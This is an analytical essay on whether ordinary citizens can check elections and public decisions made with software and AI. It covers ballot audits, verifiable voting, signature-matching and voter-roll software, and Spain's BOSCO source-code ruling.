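### Which steps a layperson can follow

Anyone can read a ballot and tally the votes with a pocket calculator. An observer who writes down each ballot as officials hold it up can repeat the whole calculation at home.

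The random draw is harder to check. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, say their version of the audit could in principle run on dice, pencil and paper. It decides about each ballot separately, as if by tossing a weighted coin, so poll workers could start on election night without a central list of ballots. For real use, they recommend a cryptographic random number generator started from a truly random number. A layperson can watch officials roll dice to get that number, but must then trust a program, or someone who reruns it, to turn the number into a list of ballots.

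Most other versions also need a list of where every ballot is stored. After a 2018 pilot in Orange County, California, Verified Voting (2020), an American group that campaigns for auditable elections, reported that making such a list without relying on the voting system can be difficult. The audit software was free, but using it took some expertise.

The gambling story makes it plausible that a score of 20 is enough, but a citizen who wants to be sure has to follow a proof or believe a statistician. A simpler rule, *DiffSum*, doesn't really remove that difficulty. Officials start with 24 ballots and stop once the square of the winner's lead in the sample is large enough compared with the sample's size. This calculation is easier, but the evidence that the rule rarely passes a wrong result comes from computer simulations.

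The German court didn't say whether citizens must also understand why a check is reliable. Checking a sample of ballots seems acceptable under its standard if citizens can see every ballot drawn and any candidate can get a full recount when doubts remain, because a full recount doesn't depend on statistical theory. Without that option, a sample would be harder to defend, since laypeople would have to take the theory that makes it convincing on trust.

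### How end-to-end verifiable voting works

Paper can't help people who vote over the internet. Cryptographers have developed another kind of system, called end-to-end verifiable, which is meant to let voters follow their own votes into the count without revealing them to anyone else. Henning, Demirel and Volkamer, in *Öffentlichkeit vs. Verifizierbarkeit*, describe a typical design from 2012:

1. **Receipt.** The system encrypts the vote and gives the voter a receipt that represents the encrypted version. A random number goes into the encryption, so two votes for the same candidate look different and the receipt doesn't show how she voted. If it did, she could sell her vote, or someone could force her to prove how she had voted.
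2. **Test.** Before casting a vote, she can make as many test votes as she likes and have the system prove that it encrypted them correctly. The system can't tell in advance which votes are tests, so it can't cheat only on the real ones.
3. **Public list.** The election office publishes all the encrypted votes online. She looks for hers, or gives the receipt to someone she trusts to look for her.
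4. **Proof of the tally.** Several servers in turn shuffle the votes and change how they look in encrypted form, so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server publishes a mathematical proof that it didn't alter any votes. The authorities then decrypt the votes, with another proof, and anyone can add them up.

The published proofs are a certificate that a person with the right program can use to confirm the count from home, for every polling station at once, which nobody can do with paper ballots.

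The test is the weak point, because a voter can only test votes that she doesn't cast. Henning and colleagues illustrate this with the Tübingen constituency in the 2011 state election in Baden-Württemberg, where the Greens beat the Christian Democrats by 30,500 votes to 30,479. Changing 11 votes would have reversed the result. If every voter tests one of two ballots, each altered ballot has an even chance of going undetected, so the probability that all 11 go undetected is (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.05 percent. If only one voter in twenty ran the test, that probability would rise to about 76 percent.

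Even a voter who finds that the system mishandled her ballot may not be able to prove it. If she says she chose one candidate and the test showed another, with many systems officials cannot tell whether the software is at fault, she made a mistake, or she is lying to disrupt the election. A receipt missing from the public list is easier to deal with, because the voter can show her copy, which the system will normally have signed digitally.

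Some designs, such as Prêt à Voter, try to make the checks easier. Each paper ballot lists the candidates in a different random order. The voter marks her choice, tears off the half with the names and destroys it. The other half shows only the position of her mark and a code for the candidate order. She takes a copy home to compare with the public list. Before the election, officials open a random sample of ballots in public to see whether the codes match the printed orders.

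Rivest's ThreeBallot uses no cryptography. Each ballot has three columns, and the voter marks the candidate she wants in two of them and every other candidate in one. She separates the columns, hands in all three and keeps a copy of one. Officials get each candidate's total by subtracting the number of voters from the candidate's number of marks. In *Verifizierbarkeit elektronischer Wahlen* (2009), Langer, Schmidt and Volkamer thought that voters would find it confusing to mark candidates they don't want. They concluded that verification requiring nothing of the voter hardly seems achievable.

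### Does a mathematical proof count as a lay check?

German lawyers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether such systems meet the Constitutional Court's requirements. The two sides overlap, and the computer scientist Melanie Volkamer has co-written articles on both.

In *Verifizierbarkeit und Öffentlichkeitsgrundsatz bei elektronischen Wahlen*, Richter, Langer and colleagues accept that cryptographic verification offers far better control than paper, even if every citizen made full use of the chance to watch a paper count. But it offers this control only to experts, and the court asked for a check by laypeople. Whether cryptography can meet that requirement therefore depends on whether someone can present the proofs so that every citizen understands them without blind trust at the crucial points, and they doubt that anyone can.

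Henning, Budurushi and Volkamer take a more permissive view in *Elektronische Wahlen durch Stimmzettelbelege?* (2014), arguing that citizens may use helper programs to check an election as long as the programs are independent of the voting machine. They reason that the court allows electronic voting in principle, so it would be contradictory to trust citizens to vote electronically but forbid them to check electronically. They add that technology has become part of everyday life and that, under the constitution, people are members of a community and can't demand that everything stay as it was.

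They require, however, that voters be able to use the programs without mistakes and understand what the result means, and they say it was still an open question whether voters could. They also read the ruling as forbidding purely electronic storage, so the full encrypted votes would have to stay in the polling station on paper. Internet voting has no polling station, so this argument gives it little support.

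The claim of contradiction seems weak. People can vote electronically without understanding the machine, but the court's whole complaint was that voters could not tell what the machine had done with the vote. A helper program might answer that complaint, or voters might just have to trust that program too.

A better argument for the permissive side is that checking paper ballots also requires trust. A voter can watch one room on election night, but she has to rely on other people for the thousands of rooms she can't see. With cryptography, she relies on the people who wrote the helper programs, and she can compare several programs from rival parties. However, the observers in the other rooms are citizens doing something she could have done herself, while very few people could write or examine a helper program. If the court meant what it said about checking being every citizen's task, that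 difference counts against cryptography, at least for parliamentary elections.

The standard is probably lower for elections to social insurance bodies, universities and works councils. Richter and colleagues argue that these elections don't transfer the people's sovereign power, so ordinary citizens need only be able to check the count. Cryptography could then offer more than the law requires in many of these elections.

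Germany has since tried online voting in its social elections, in which about 52 million people can choose representatives to their pension and health insurers. *Evoting at the German Social Elections* (Bagnato, Müller-Török and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the 2023 pilot. An outside expert had to check basic IT security, such as whether backups existed, but not whether the system protected the secrecy of the vote. The system put each encrypted vote in a digital envelope linked to the voter, much like a postal vote. An official can permanently separate a paper ballot from its envelope, but electronic copies may still link the vote to the voter.

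According to the paper, an encrypted voting system that only imitates the postal vote allows no meaningful independent recount. If the election office hands over only the opened votes, the recounters have to trust the office they are supposed to check. If it hands over the envelopes and the key, they can see how everyone voted. Published proofs of the tally are meant to avoid this dilemma, which encryption alone does not solve.

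### Whether voters check

All these systems except the hand-marked ballot depend on voters taking an extra step. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check a machine's printout and are unlikely to notice altered votes.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) describes the best-known experiment. 241 people voted in a mock election at a realistic polling place, using real ballot-marking devices modified to put an error on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 percent of participants reviewed their ballots, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Telling voters aloud to review the printout and giving them a written list of the candidates to vote for both helped significantly, but the researchers doubted that the improvement would be enough in a close election.

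Suppose that 100,000 people vote on such devices and one candidate wins by 1,000 votes, or one percentage point. Software that switches just over 500 ballots reverses the result. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters complain, officials hear from about 33 people. With a thousand voters per polling place, most polling places get no complaints, and officials at the others will probably assume that somebody pressed the wrong button. As with the cryptographic test, the voter can't prove what she pressed.

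Later research suggests that voters miss altered printouts mostly because they don't check them. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, in *Voter Verification of Ballot Marking Device Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, also altered printouts in a mock election and found that people who examined them usually spotted the changes, but most people didn't examine them. In Georgia, where nearly everyone who votes in person uses these devices, Haynes and Hood watched real voters in November 2020 for a state-commissioned study. Fewer than one in five looked at the printout for at least five seconds.

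Online voters don't do much better. Estonians can use a phone app to confirm that the server received the vote they meant to cast, but they have typically checked only about one online vote in twenty. In Switzerland, online voters are supposed to compare codes on the screen with codes on a sheet they got by post. They do this at home, so it is hard to know how many really compare them.

A few voters who check carefully can protect everyone else if the software cheats on a large scale and officials take complaints seriously. But according to Jamroga and colleagues, voters' private checks give the public no evidence unless it knows how many people checked, how well they did it and what happened to the errors they found. Election offices seldom collect this information.

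The German Interior Ministry's objection to machine-printed records is therefore stronger than it first seemed, because a printout that voters can check but don't is weak evidence of how they voted. Rivest and Wack gave a similar warning in 2006, writing that software independence quickly turns into dependence if the checks are too difficult to use. Hand-marked ballots largely avoid the problem, because voters make the record themselves.

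### AI before the count

The definition of software independence covers the software that records votes, counts them and reports the result. Jamroga and colleagues explicitly leave out the software that decides who may vote. A risk-limiting audit samples the ballots in the boxes, so it can't find one that officials refused to accept. American election offices mostly use AI in the steps that neither covers, where officials decide who may vote and which ballots to accept.

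In 2020, 33 states required officials to compare the signature on a postal ballot with one on file. *Algorithmic Elections*, a survey in the Michigan Law Review, found that at least 29 counties in eight states used software for this. A machine-learned model compares features such as height, width and stroke direction, and approves the signature if the similarity passes a threshold. Counties set their own thresholds, so one may approve a signature that another would flag. In many places, staff look only at flagged signatures.

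Estimates of the accuracy of signature-matching software conflict, and some are as low as 74 percent. Developers often train it only on English handwriting, and the signature on file may be a scrawl from an electronic pad at a driving licence office. Ten North Carolina counties tried such software in 2024 without letting it affect which votes counted. According to The Fulcrum's 2026 opinion piece *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, the software failed to match about 11 percent of signatures, and staff then approved most of those.

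A voter whose ballot is rejected over her signature can check that decision more easily than almost any other an AI system makes about her, because she knows whether she signed the envelope and doesn't need to understand how the software compares strokes. But she has to be told of the rejection in time to act, and in 2020 only 18 states required officials to notify voters. Other citizens can check very little, because the signatures are private and vendors don't have to publish their error rates. If the software accepts a forged signature, the forgery may go unnoticed.

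Officials also use software to find registered voters who have died, moved or lost the right to vote. It compares the voter roll with other records, which is difficult because John Jones and John X. Jones may or may not be the same man. Some of this software is closer to a rule-based system than to a learned model, but it can still go badly wrong. Kansas ran a programme called Crosscheck that looked for people registered in more than one state. *Algorithmic Elections* cites an estimate that Crosscheck wrongly flagged about 200 registrations used to cast legitimate votes for every real duplicate it removed. Kansas suspended it in 2019 after a lawsuit.

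A voter flagged for removal also knows whether the flag is correct, since she knows where she lives and that she is alive. She can look up her registration, but she has to think of doing so before the deadline. States often send a postcard first, but many people never reply because it looks like junk mail or doesn't arrive. Checking the purge as a whole is harder for a citizen, because ERIC, a non-profit organisation that matches records for many states, has a membership agreement that bars those states from giving its data to third parties. At least one study has nevertheless found that ERIC's lists lead officials to wrongly remove minority voters more often than other voters.

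The Fulcrum reports that AI is not yet counting votes in the United States. The obvious next use would be interpreting unclear ballots, such as those with stray marks, damage or two ovals filled in where only one is allowed. The article argues that people should decide these cases, because a few such ballots can settle a close race and the public can't examine how a model interprets a ballot.

That is sensible for the final decision, but a first reading by AI would worry a citizen less than the other two uses, because the paper ballots survive and people reread them in a hand audit without seeing the model's reading. If they disagree about a half-filled oval, they can put the ballot on a table for everyone in the room to see.

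## The case for extending the rule beyond elections, premise by premise

The German court required a check by ordinary citizens because an election hands power to the state. Afterwards the state uses that power, for instance when it sets a benefit, detains a suspect or refuses a visa. An argument that AI should be publicly examinable there too could run as follows:

1. Public power needs the well-founded trust of the people subject to it, as well as good outcomes.
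2. People have such trust only if they can check for themselves, not if they merely receive assurances.
3. AI removes checks that people used to have and spreads a single error across many cases.
4. Appeals and judicial review do not replace the lost check.
5. No competing interest outweighs it.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has a strong reason to accept public examinability for high-stakes public decisions by AI in general. But each one faces a serious objection, and the philosophers and lawyers who defend parts of the argument mostly want something less demanding than the German rule.

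### Are good outcomes enough?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Lazar separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to it. Good results bear only on the first. Lazar thinks the other two matter because one person's power over others threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their joint control over how they live. This leads him to a "publicity requirement", under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

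One of Lazar's examples is a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. She is a constable, but neither of you can show it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority over you, since that authority consists partly in your being able to know about it. The example is persuasive, but a badge would solve the problem. It therefore supports letting citizens check who appointed an official, but not whether each of her orders is correct.

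Lazar gives two replies to the objection that people care about results, as when a patient chooses a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. The first is that the same reasoning would justify obeying a wise and benign dictator. Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept that in theory and doubt that such dictators exist. His second and more useful reply is that patients can rely on a drug doctors can't explain because trials have measured how well it works, but nobody can run a comparable test on many government predictions. If a judge detains a defendant because software rates him as dangerous, no one will ever learn what he would have done if released.

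Suppose an oracle decided every benefit claim and was always right, but nobody could check it. People couldn't tell it apart from an oracle that was wrong a tenth of the time, so they would have no better grounds for trusting it. A person who cares only about outcomes therefore still needs some way to find out what the outcomes are. People could check the oracle's results without understanding how it works. If officials carefully decided a few thousand of the same claims by hand and the oracle matched them every time, people would have good grounds for trusting it.

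Lazar thinks a community that relies on models it can't understand would still be less self-governing. He compares it to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. She is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and knows why they are good ones. This seems right for decisions about what the rules should be, but it is less convincing for deciding whether a claimant worked 225 hours, because the community made its choice when parliament set the threshold.

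For some decisions, it isn't clear that there is a right answer for even a perfect oracle to give. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews one voter a year and then decides who will run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss the story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* and argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to represent it. If so, Multivac can't be right about what the people want as an oracle can be right about someone's hours. Sentencing probably lies in between. *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* starts from an algorithm that seems very good at setting sentences and asks how to compare it with human judges, which is hard without first agreeing on what makes a sentence good. The appeal to outcomes is therefore strongest where the law fixes a right answer, which is also where a lay check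 is easiest to provide.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defends the first premise on different grounds, arguing that people may reject a system however well it performs. Social media let far more people publish, yet it provoked a long dispute over why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. However, Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that someone exercises power rightfully. People can see a bad system as legitimate or a good one as illegitimate, so legitimacy in this sense falls short of well-founded trust.

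Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, would probably object even to an oracle that people could check. They argue that a decision counts as made in the public's name only if it is transparent and open to participation and challenge. They say AI often fails these conditions for structural rather than temporary reasons. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) similarly predicts that the problems it identifies will persist even if engineers overcome bias and opacity.

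These reasons support keeping decisions in human hands more than making them checkable. If Dorfman and Harel are right, a benefit calculation that every claimant could repeat by hand might still not be a genuinely public decision. That standard seems too strict for adding up hours, which the state has long left to calculators, but more plausible for sentencing.

### Do people have to check for themselves?

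Most people cross bridges and take medicines without checking anything. They reasonably rely on engineers, regulators and pharmacists. It is not obvious why software that assesses benefit claims should be different.

Lazar argues that patients can reasonably rely on medicine when people can test the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Bridges meet similar conditions, since everybody knows when one collapses and engineers want their bridges to stand. But a wrongful refusal of benefits looks the same as a correct one, since both arrive as a letter, and an agency under pressure to cut spending saves money on every wrongful refusal that nobody contests.

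This is a good reason not to take the agency's word, but a weaker reason to require that laypeople be able to check its decisions, because independent experts with access to the files might meet all three conditions. We need a further argument to show that any citizen, and not just someone outside the agency, must be able to check. Lazar supplies part of it by arguing that officials act in everyone's name and with everyone's resources, so they owe an explanation primarily to the whole political community, and not only to the person whose case they decided.

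But he relaxes this duty a good deal. Officials must be able to explain a decision on request, but they needn't explain every one. It may be enough to show that the decision system as a whole is legitimate. Where openness would let people game the system, officials may explain it to elected representatives instead of the public. A court that refused to let a government institute inspect voting machines on voters' behalf would probably reject that last exception.

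Abiri would similarly allow an agency that can't explain each decision to publish stable principles for the system, send short letters with reasons when a lot is at stake, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written "constitution", and Abiri's earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), proposes that the public should help write such documents. Citizens could then debate the principles behind a system, but Abiri concedes that even transparent principles do little to show how the system reached a particular decision.

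The German lawyer Djeffal (2019), in *AI, Democracy and the Law*, comes closest to the court's standard. He suggests that designers aim for systems that everyone affected can understand, including the choices behind them and ways to change them, though he says designers will hardly ever achieve this fully.

None of these writers shows that any citizen must be able to check every decision. The court reached that conclusion for elections because it regarded them as the common business of all citizens. The rules of a welfare system are common business too, but a particular claim is mostly the claimant's own business, and her file is private. The second premise would be more defensible if it required only that any citizen be able to check the rule and that the person affected be able to check how the agency applied it to her.

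### A fair lottery and an unjust rule

Suppose a state has 1,000 residence permits for 5,000 equally qualified applicants and allocates them by drawing numbered balls in a public square. Everyone can see that each applicant has a one-in-five chance. Losing applicants get no reason why their numbers didn't come up, because there isn't one. The draw still satisfies public examinability, so people can have well-founded trust in a decision that comes with no explanation.

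Checking that officials followed a procedure can't show that the procedure suits the question. People accept an open draw among applicants because their claims are equal, but nobody would accept one to decide which of five suspects committed a burglary. Spectators could confirm that the draw was fair, but guilt depends on what the suspects did.

Suppose a law halves the pension of everyone whose surname begins with a letter after M. The office always applies the law correctly, and any pensioner can check that it does. Pensioners then have good reason to trust the office's accuracy, but no reason to think that the state treats them fairly. The first two premises are therefore too strong if "trust" means trust that a decision is just. A lay check mainly gives people reason to trust that officials followed the rule.

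Being able to check a rule doesn't make it just, but the pensioners are still better off than the French households with secret fraud scores, because they know what the state is doing to them and which law they want repealed.

### What AI takes away, and what was never there

Critics of strict demands on AI see a double standard, because officials' minds are opaque too. A caseworker who refuses a claim may be tired or prejudiced, and she may have thought of the reasons in her letter only after deciding.

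Lazar replies that people need to know which procedure an official followed, what evidence and rationale she relied on, whether she treated like cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. They don't need to know what she was really thinking. For example, a claimant can check a letter that lists her hours as 210 and the threshold as 225.

This answers the objection, but it also weakens the third premise, because Lazar believes that AI systems could give the same kind of account with existing technology. A program that applies the hours rule can print the same letter. The claimant loses her ability to check the decision when the agency replaces a stated criterion with a score, or when a contractor keeps the criteria secret. Using AI doesn't always involve either. For some tasks, people couldn't explain their decisions in much detail either. An election official who compares two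 signatures by eye can seldom say much more than that they look different, so the voter loses little explanation when software does the comparison.

The other half of the premise is about scale. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, nobody could have influenced so many bail decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

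But a shared error is also easier to correct. If a hundred caseworkers each misread the law differently, someone has to find a hundred mistakes. If one program wrongly cuts the payments of 10,000 people, a single successful complaint can expose the fault for all of them. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding up her hours and noticing the error. The probability that nobody notices is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent. The agency still has to treat the complaint as a sign of a fault in the program, not as one claimant's bad arithmetic.

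This calculation works for a system like the Danish one, where each person can confirm their own result, but not for the French fraud scores. The scale of AI errors is therefore a good argument for lay checks on rule-based systems, but for predictive machine-learning models it is mostly an argument for statistical analysis, which few citizens can do.

### Why an appeal may not be enough

A voter can't appeal against the miscounting of her ballot, because the vote is secret and nobody can tell which ballot is hers. If the only record is a faulty electronic one, nobody can reconstruct the true result. But a benefit decision has a name, a file and usually some payslips attached, so people can check it again. The Danish municipalities could redo their cases by hand after the software got them wrong. This ability to correct mistakes is probably the most important difference between most other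 public decisions and elections, and it suggests that a state can let AI decide first as long as people can have the decision corrected later.

But many people who can't tell whether a decision is right will never appeal. Appeals also tend to catch only errors that hurt the person affected, since people don't appeal against an overpayment or a score that wrongly clears them of fraud.

Some decisions can't be reconstructed even with the complete file. An appeal court can reconsider whether to detain a defendant, but it is no better able than the first judge to find out whether the prediction about him was correct. Where reconstruction is possible, it may take a long time. At the Danish rate of thirty minutes to three hours per case, rechecking 100,000 decisions would take 50,000 to 300,000 hours.

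German courts have sometimes been more flexible about substitutes than the voting-machine ruling suggests. Djeffal describes a pattern he calls democratic rebalancing, in which judges allow a shift of power if something else makes up for the lost democratic control. In its 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court let Germany transfer powers to the European Union but required that the national legislature have an effective role in European decisions. In 2016 the constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg accepted a transfer of power from a university's professors to its president, provided that the president became accountable to the professors, which in practice meant an election. Djeffal would likewise ask what could restore the balance when a decision is delegated to AI, rather than whether the delegation is undemocratic.

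A strong right of appeal could be part of the answer. The agency would have to tell the claimant which facts and which rule it used, so that she could tell whether she had grounds to appeal. Someone who doesn't rely on the same software would have to redo the decision, or the same error might recur. Abiri adds that remedies should correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. Where an agency meets these conditions, the fourth premise looks false for decisions that depend on facts the claimant can document. It remains plausible for predictions, because an appeal can't establish a correct answer that nobody knows.

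### How much accuracy people would give up

A simple system that people can follow may make more mistakes than a complex one that they can't. If so, requiring checkable systems means that some people wrongly lose benefits or go to jail so that everyone can see what happened. This is the most serious objection to the fifth premise. In 2019, a British study asked the public which kind of system they would choose.

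The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned two citizens' juries together with a health research centre in Manchester. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe, the organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England, and put half on a jury in Manchester and half on one in Coventry. Each jury met for five days. The jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, and others covered the law and the trade-off itself. They then voted on four scenarios, choosing each time among three imaginary systems. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the options, and van der Veer and colleagues give the combined votes:

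| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors wanted a fast and correct answer. They thought that patients seldom ask how doctors reached a diagnosis and can't change the facts behind it. One compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won. Patients who weren't matched might care more about how the decision was made. For jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision, do better next time or find out whether the system was biased. Some doubted that AI could judge something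 as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

Only the offender scenario, of the four, clearly involves a high-stakes public decision in the sense used here, since it concerns a police force and someone's liberty. It is also where jurors gave up the most accuracy. For every 1,000 offenders, the fully explained system would get 250 wrong and the unexplained one 50. Fifteen of the 36 jurors still preferred the fully explained system, and 28 in total chose one of the two less accurate systems.

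That supports the fifth premise to some extent, but according to the ICO, none of the jurors concluded that AI should provide an explanation in every context. Only one wanted AI to explain decisions that a human would not normally explain. On this point the jurors mostly agreed with the critics of a double standard. The professionals the ICO consulted afterwards were divided. Some thought people were asking more of AI than of officials for no good reason, while others said AI should meet a higher standard because humans often give convenient explanations instead of true ones.

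These votes are limited evidence for several reasons. The organisers picked the accuracy figures to make the choices clear, not to describe real systems. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from people who might use the software, such as recruiters, but not from anyone it might reject. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the ICO itself acknowledged that stressing the systems' accuracy without mentioning their limitations may have led jurors to trust AI decisions. The jurors also voted on explanations for the person affected, and nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up so that any citizen could check a decision.

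The trade-off may also be smaller than the juries assumed. Van der Veer and colleagues note that relatively simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones. Lazar notes that several models may perform about equally well overall but treat particular people very differently. If one of them is easy to check, an agency can choose it without losing accuracy. The German court reasoned similarly about voting machines and counting errors. Applied to other decisions, this reasoning would require an agency to try a checkable system and show that it performs worse before citing accuracy as a reason to use one that citizens can't check.

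### What people say they accept

Survey results on whether people regard AI decisions as legitimate depend a lot on the question asked. The jury organisers used a survey by the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, which asked 2,074 adults how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. Sixty-four percent were not very or not at all comfortable, and 26 percent were fairly or very comfortable. The organisers selected jurors with a similar mix of views, and 23 of the 36 started out uncomfortable. Yet 31 jurors later chose the unexplained system for stroke diagnosis, including at least 18 of the 23. Either the week changed their minds or their discomfort had been about something other than missing explanations.

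*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) took a more open-ended approach, with five workshops for 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The question in its subtitle is whether AI can provide "explainability, negotiability, and humanity". A lay check would not provide negotiability or humanity. Someone who wants an official to bend a rule for her may not care much that she can confirm the software applied it correctly.

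Abiri relies on research into procedural justice, which finds that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when the authorities give reasons they can understand. This suggests governments have a practical reason to explain their decisions. It doesn't show that people need to be able to check those decisions, because a clear but false explanation might make them just as willing to accept one. Opinion research is better evidence about which trade-offs people would accept than about whether their trust is well founded.

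### Gaming and delay

If an agency publishes the exact criteria its fraud model uses, cheats can adapt. Lazar accepts this, so he allows officials to explain such systems to elected representatives instead. But a system that only representatives can check isn't publicly examinable, so the fifth premise seems to fail for at least some fraud detection. It fails in fewer cases than agencies might want, because knowing an income threshold gives no unfair advantage to someone who already meets it, and an agency's reasons for hiding which households it investigates don't justify hiding why it stopped a payment.

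Delay is a harder problem. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and an OECD finding that only 46 percent of the world's people live under the protection of the law. Speed mattered little to the German court because paper counts took only hours. But for someone who has waited ten years for a hearing, a decision she can't fully check may be better than no decision. That is a reason to use AI in overloaded courts, but a weaker reason to use AI that nobody can check. Many of the cases easiest to automate probably depend on dates, payments and documents, which the parties can check for themselves.

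## Benefits and other administrative decisions: publishing the rules and the code

In Spain, poorer households, large families and some pensioners can get an electricity discount, the *bono social*, if their income and family circumstances meet criteria in a decree. Since November 2017, a government program called BOSCO has decided who qualifies. The electricity supplier enters the household's details, and BOSCO looks up the rest in official databases and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. The supplier has to follow that result. According to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone doesn't qualify, and applicants have no other way to get them.

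### Seven years to see one program

Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had built an online calculator for checking whether people were entitled to the discount, and its results sometimes differed from BOSCO's. In September 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council thought was protected by copyright. Civio received a description of what BOSCO does and a list of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

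Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the organisation revealed significant errors in BOSCO that same year. In court, Civio said, for example, that BOSCO refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules didn't require. The judge who first heard the case thought the two documents showed that the program worked properly, and said that applicants could still send in documents when BOSCO lacked data. The Tribunal Supremo recorded the errors as Civio's claim and didn't decide whether they existed. Civio had still found grounds for suspicion without seeing the code, because it could compare the program's behaviour with published rules.

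Two courts nevertheless sided with the government, which relied mainly on copyright and security. The Tribunal Supremo overruled them in September 2025.

The court agreed that copyright protects BOSCO, as Civio had conceded at the hearing. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and those reasons carry much less weight when a public authority writes a program because the law requires it to and doesn't compete with anyone. If the government feared misuse, it could attach conditions, such as a ban on passing on the code or a duty of confidentiality.

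The government had two expert reports on security. A government IT official warned that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach linked databases, which record who has a disability or has suffered gender violence. The National Cryptologic Centre said that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The Tribunal Supremo accepted this, but reasoned that if a risk common to all programs were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever see the code of a public program, and the legislature had made no such exception. It said the lower courts should have weighed the risk in this case against the public interest. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also expose flaws so that they can be fixed, and noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app.

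They had no evidence that scrutiny would make BOSCO safer overall and said only that it might. The decision depended on the burden of proof. An authority that wants to keep code secret must show a specific danger, and the government had described only a general one.

Its lawyers had a better argument, which was that BOSCO was only a tool and that whether a refusal was lawful depended on the decree, which anyone could consult. The first judge agreed that it was always possible to check whether an applicant met the requirements. That is true of a single refusal, though it means checking the result instead of the process. But a household that gets no reasons has to go through every criterion to guess which one it failed according to BOSCO. It must also complain to a consumer office, because the discount appears on a private company's bill. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del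 Tribunal Supremo* points out that the case about the code did not review any individual refusal.

The Tribunal Supremo also stressed that an automated error repeats in every similar case, and that Spain had no independent authority to supervise such programs. It held that a functional description wasn't enough. Such a description shows only what the programmers meant BOSCO to do, so checking whether it does that requires the code.

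### What the ruling has changed so far

The judgment is more cautious than Civio (2025), which announced that the ruling applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court wrote that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and its reasoning on copyright depends heavily on the state's ownership of BOSCO. A court could rule differently on a fraud model that an agency licenses from a company.

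The government was also slow to comply. At the end of 2025, Civio still had no code, and it made enforcing the judgment a goal for 2026. It had already counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish authorities ignored between 2015 and March 2025. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reported in August that Civio was preparing new requests, including for algorithms used in social security and employment services, and looking for two or three cases to take to court. At the end of that month, Civio's English news page had no announcement that it had received the code, but this is weak evidence because the page's latest item was from November 2025.

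Even prompt delivery would not have solved a larger problem. CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* reported in September 2026 that more than half of the households entitled to the discount don't receive it. Many of them have probably never applied, so there is no BOSCO decision in their cases to check for errors by reading the code.

### Whether a skilled intermediary closes the gap

Few applicants for the electricity discount can read source code, and the German court thought source code was of little use to voters for the same reason. But the Spanish judges were applying a right to information, which doesn't depend on whether the average citizen can use what she receives. They described Civio as a watchdog that works on the public's behalf.

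The German court also worried that the published program might not be the one in use. This is less of a problem for benefits, because Civio could run real applicants' details through the code, with their permission, and check whether the result matches the answer the applicants got from their supplier. Votes can't be checked this way because ballots are secret.

Civio's calculator is arguably more useful to citizens than the code. A household answers questions about its income and members, then compares the result with BOSCO's. This takes no technical expertise, and people who haven't applied can use the calculator too. Users rely on Civio's reading of the decree, but they can read the decree themselves or try a rival calculator. Civio has built a similar simulator for a table of risk factors that Spanish prisons have used since 1993 when deciding on temporary release.

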